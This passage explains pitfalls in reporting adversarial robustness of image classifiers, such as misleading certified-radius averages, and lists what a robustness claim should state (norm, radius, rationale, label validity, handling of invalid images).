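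Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods had raised the average while consistently making networks less robust on hard images. They then reached the best average yet on CIFAR-10, partly by discarding hard images from training and concentrating on easy ones. They recommend that researchers stop using the average and report the distribution of p instead.

The average also increases when a certificate extends past the distance at which an image's true label changes. If the label changes at a distance of 0.5, a certificate at radius 2 guarantees mistakes, yet it adds four times as much to the average as a certificate at 0.5.

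### What a claim of robustness should state

- **The norm**, with the scale of the input values, since 0.1 means something different on preprocessed images.
- **The radius** used for evaluation, the training radius if it differs, and the scores at several other radii. The claim should also say whether each score comes from an attack or a certificate.
- **The reason for the radius.** Teymourian and colleagues use 3/255 for grey images of kidney cells, partly to avoid changing the true labels. For their other datasets they follow earlier work and use 8/255.
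- **Evidence that labels survive**: how many people labelled how many attacked images, which answers they could choose, and how they labelled the originals.
- **The treatment of invalid images**: the rule for identifying them, how many there were, and the score with and without them. The claim should also say whether anyone checked the images that the network got "right".
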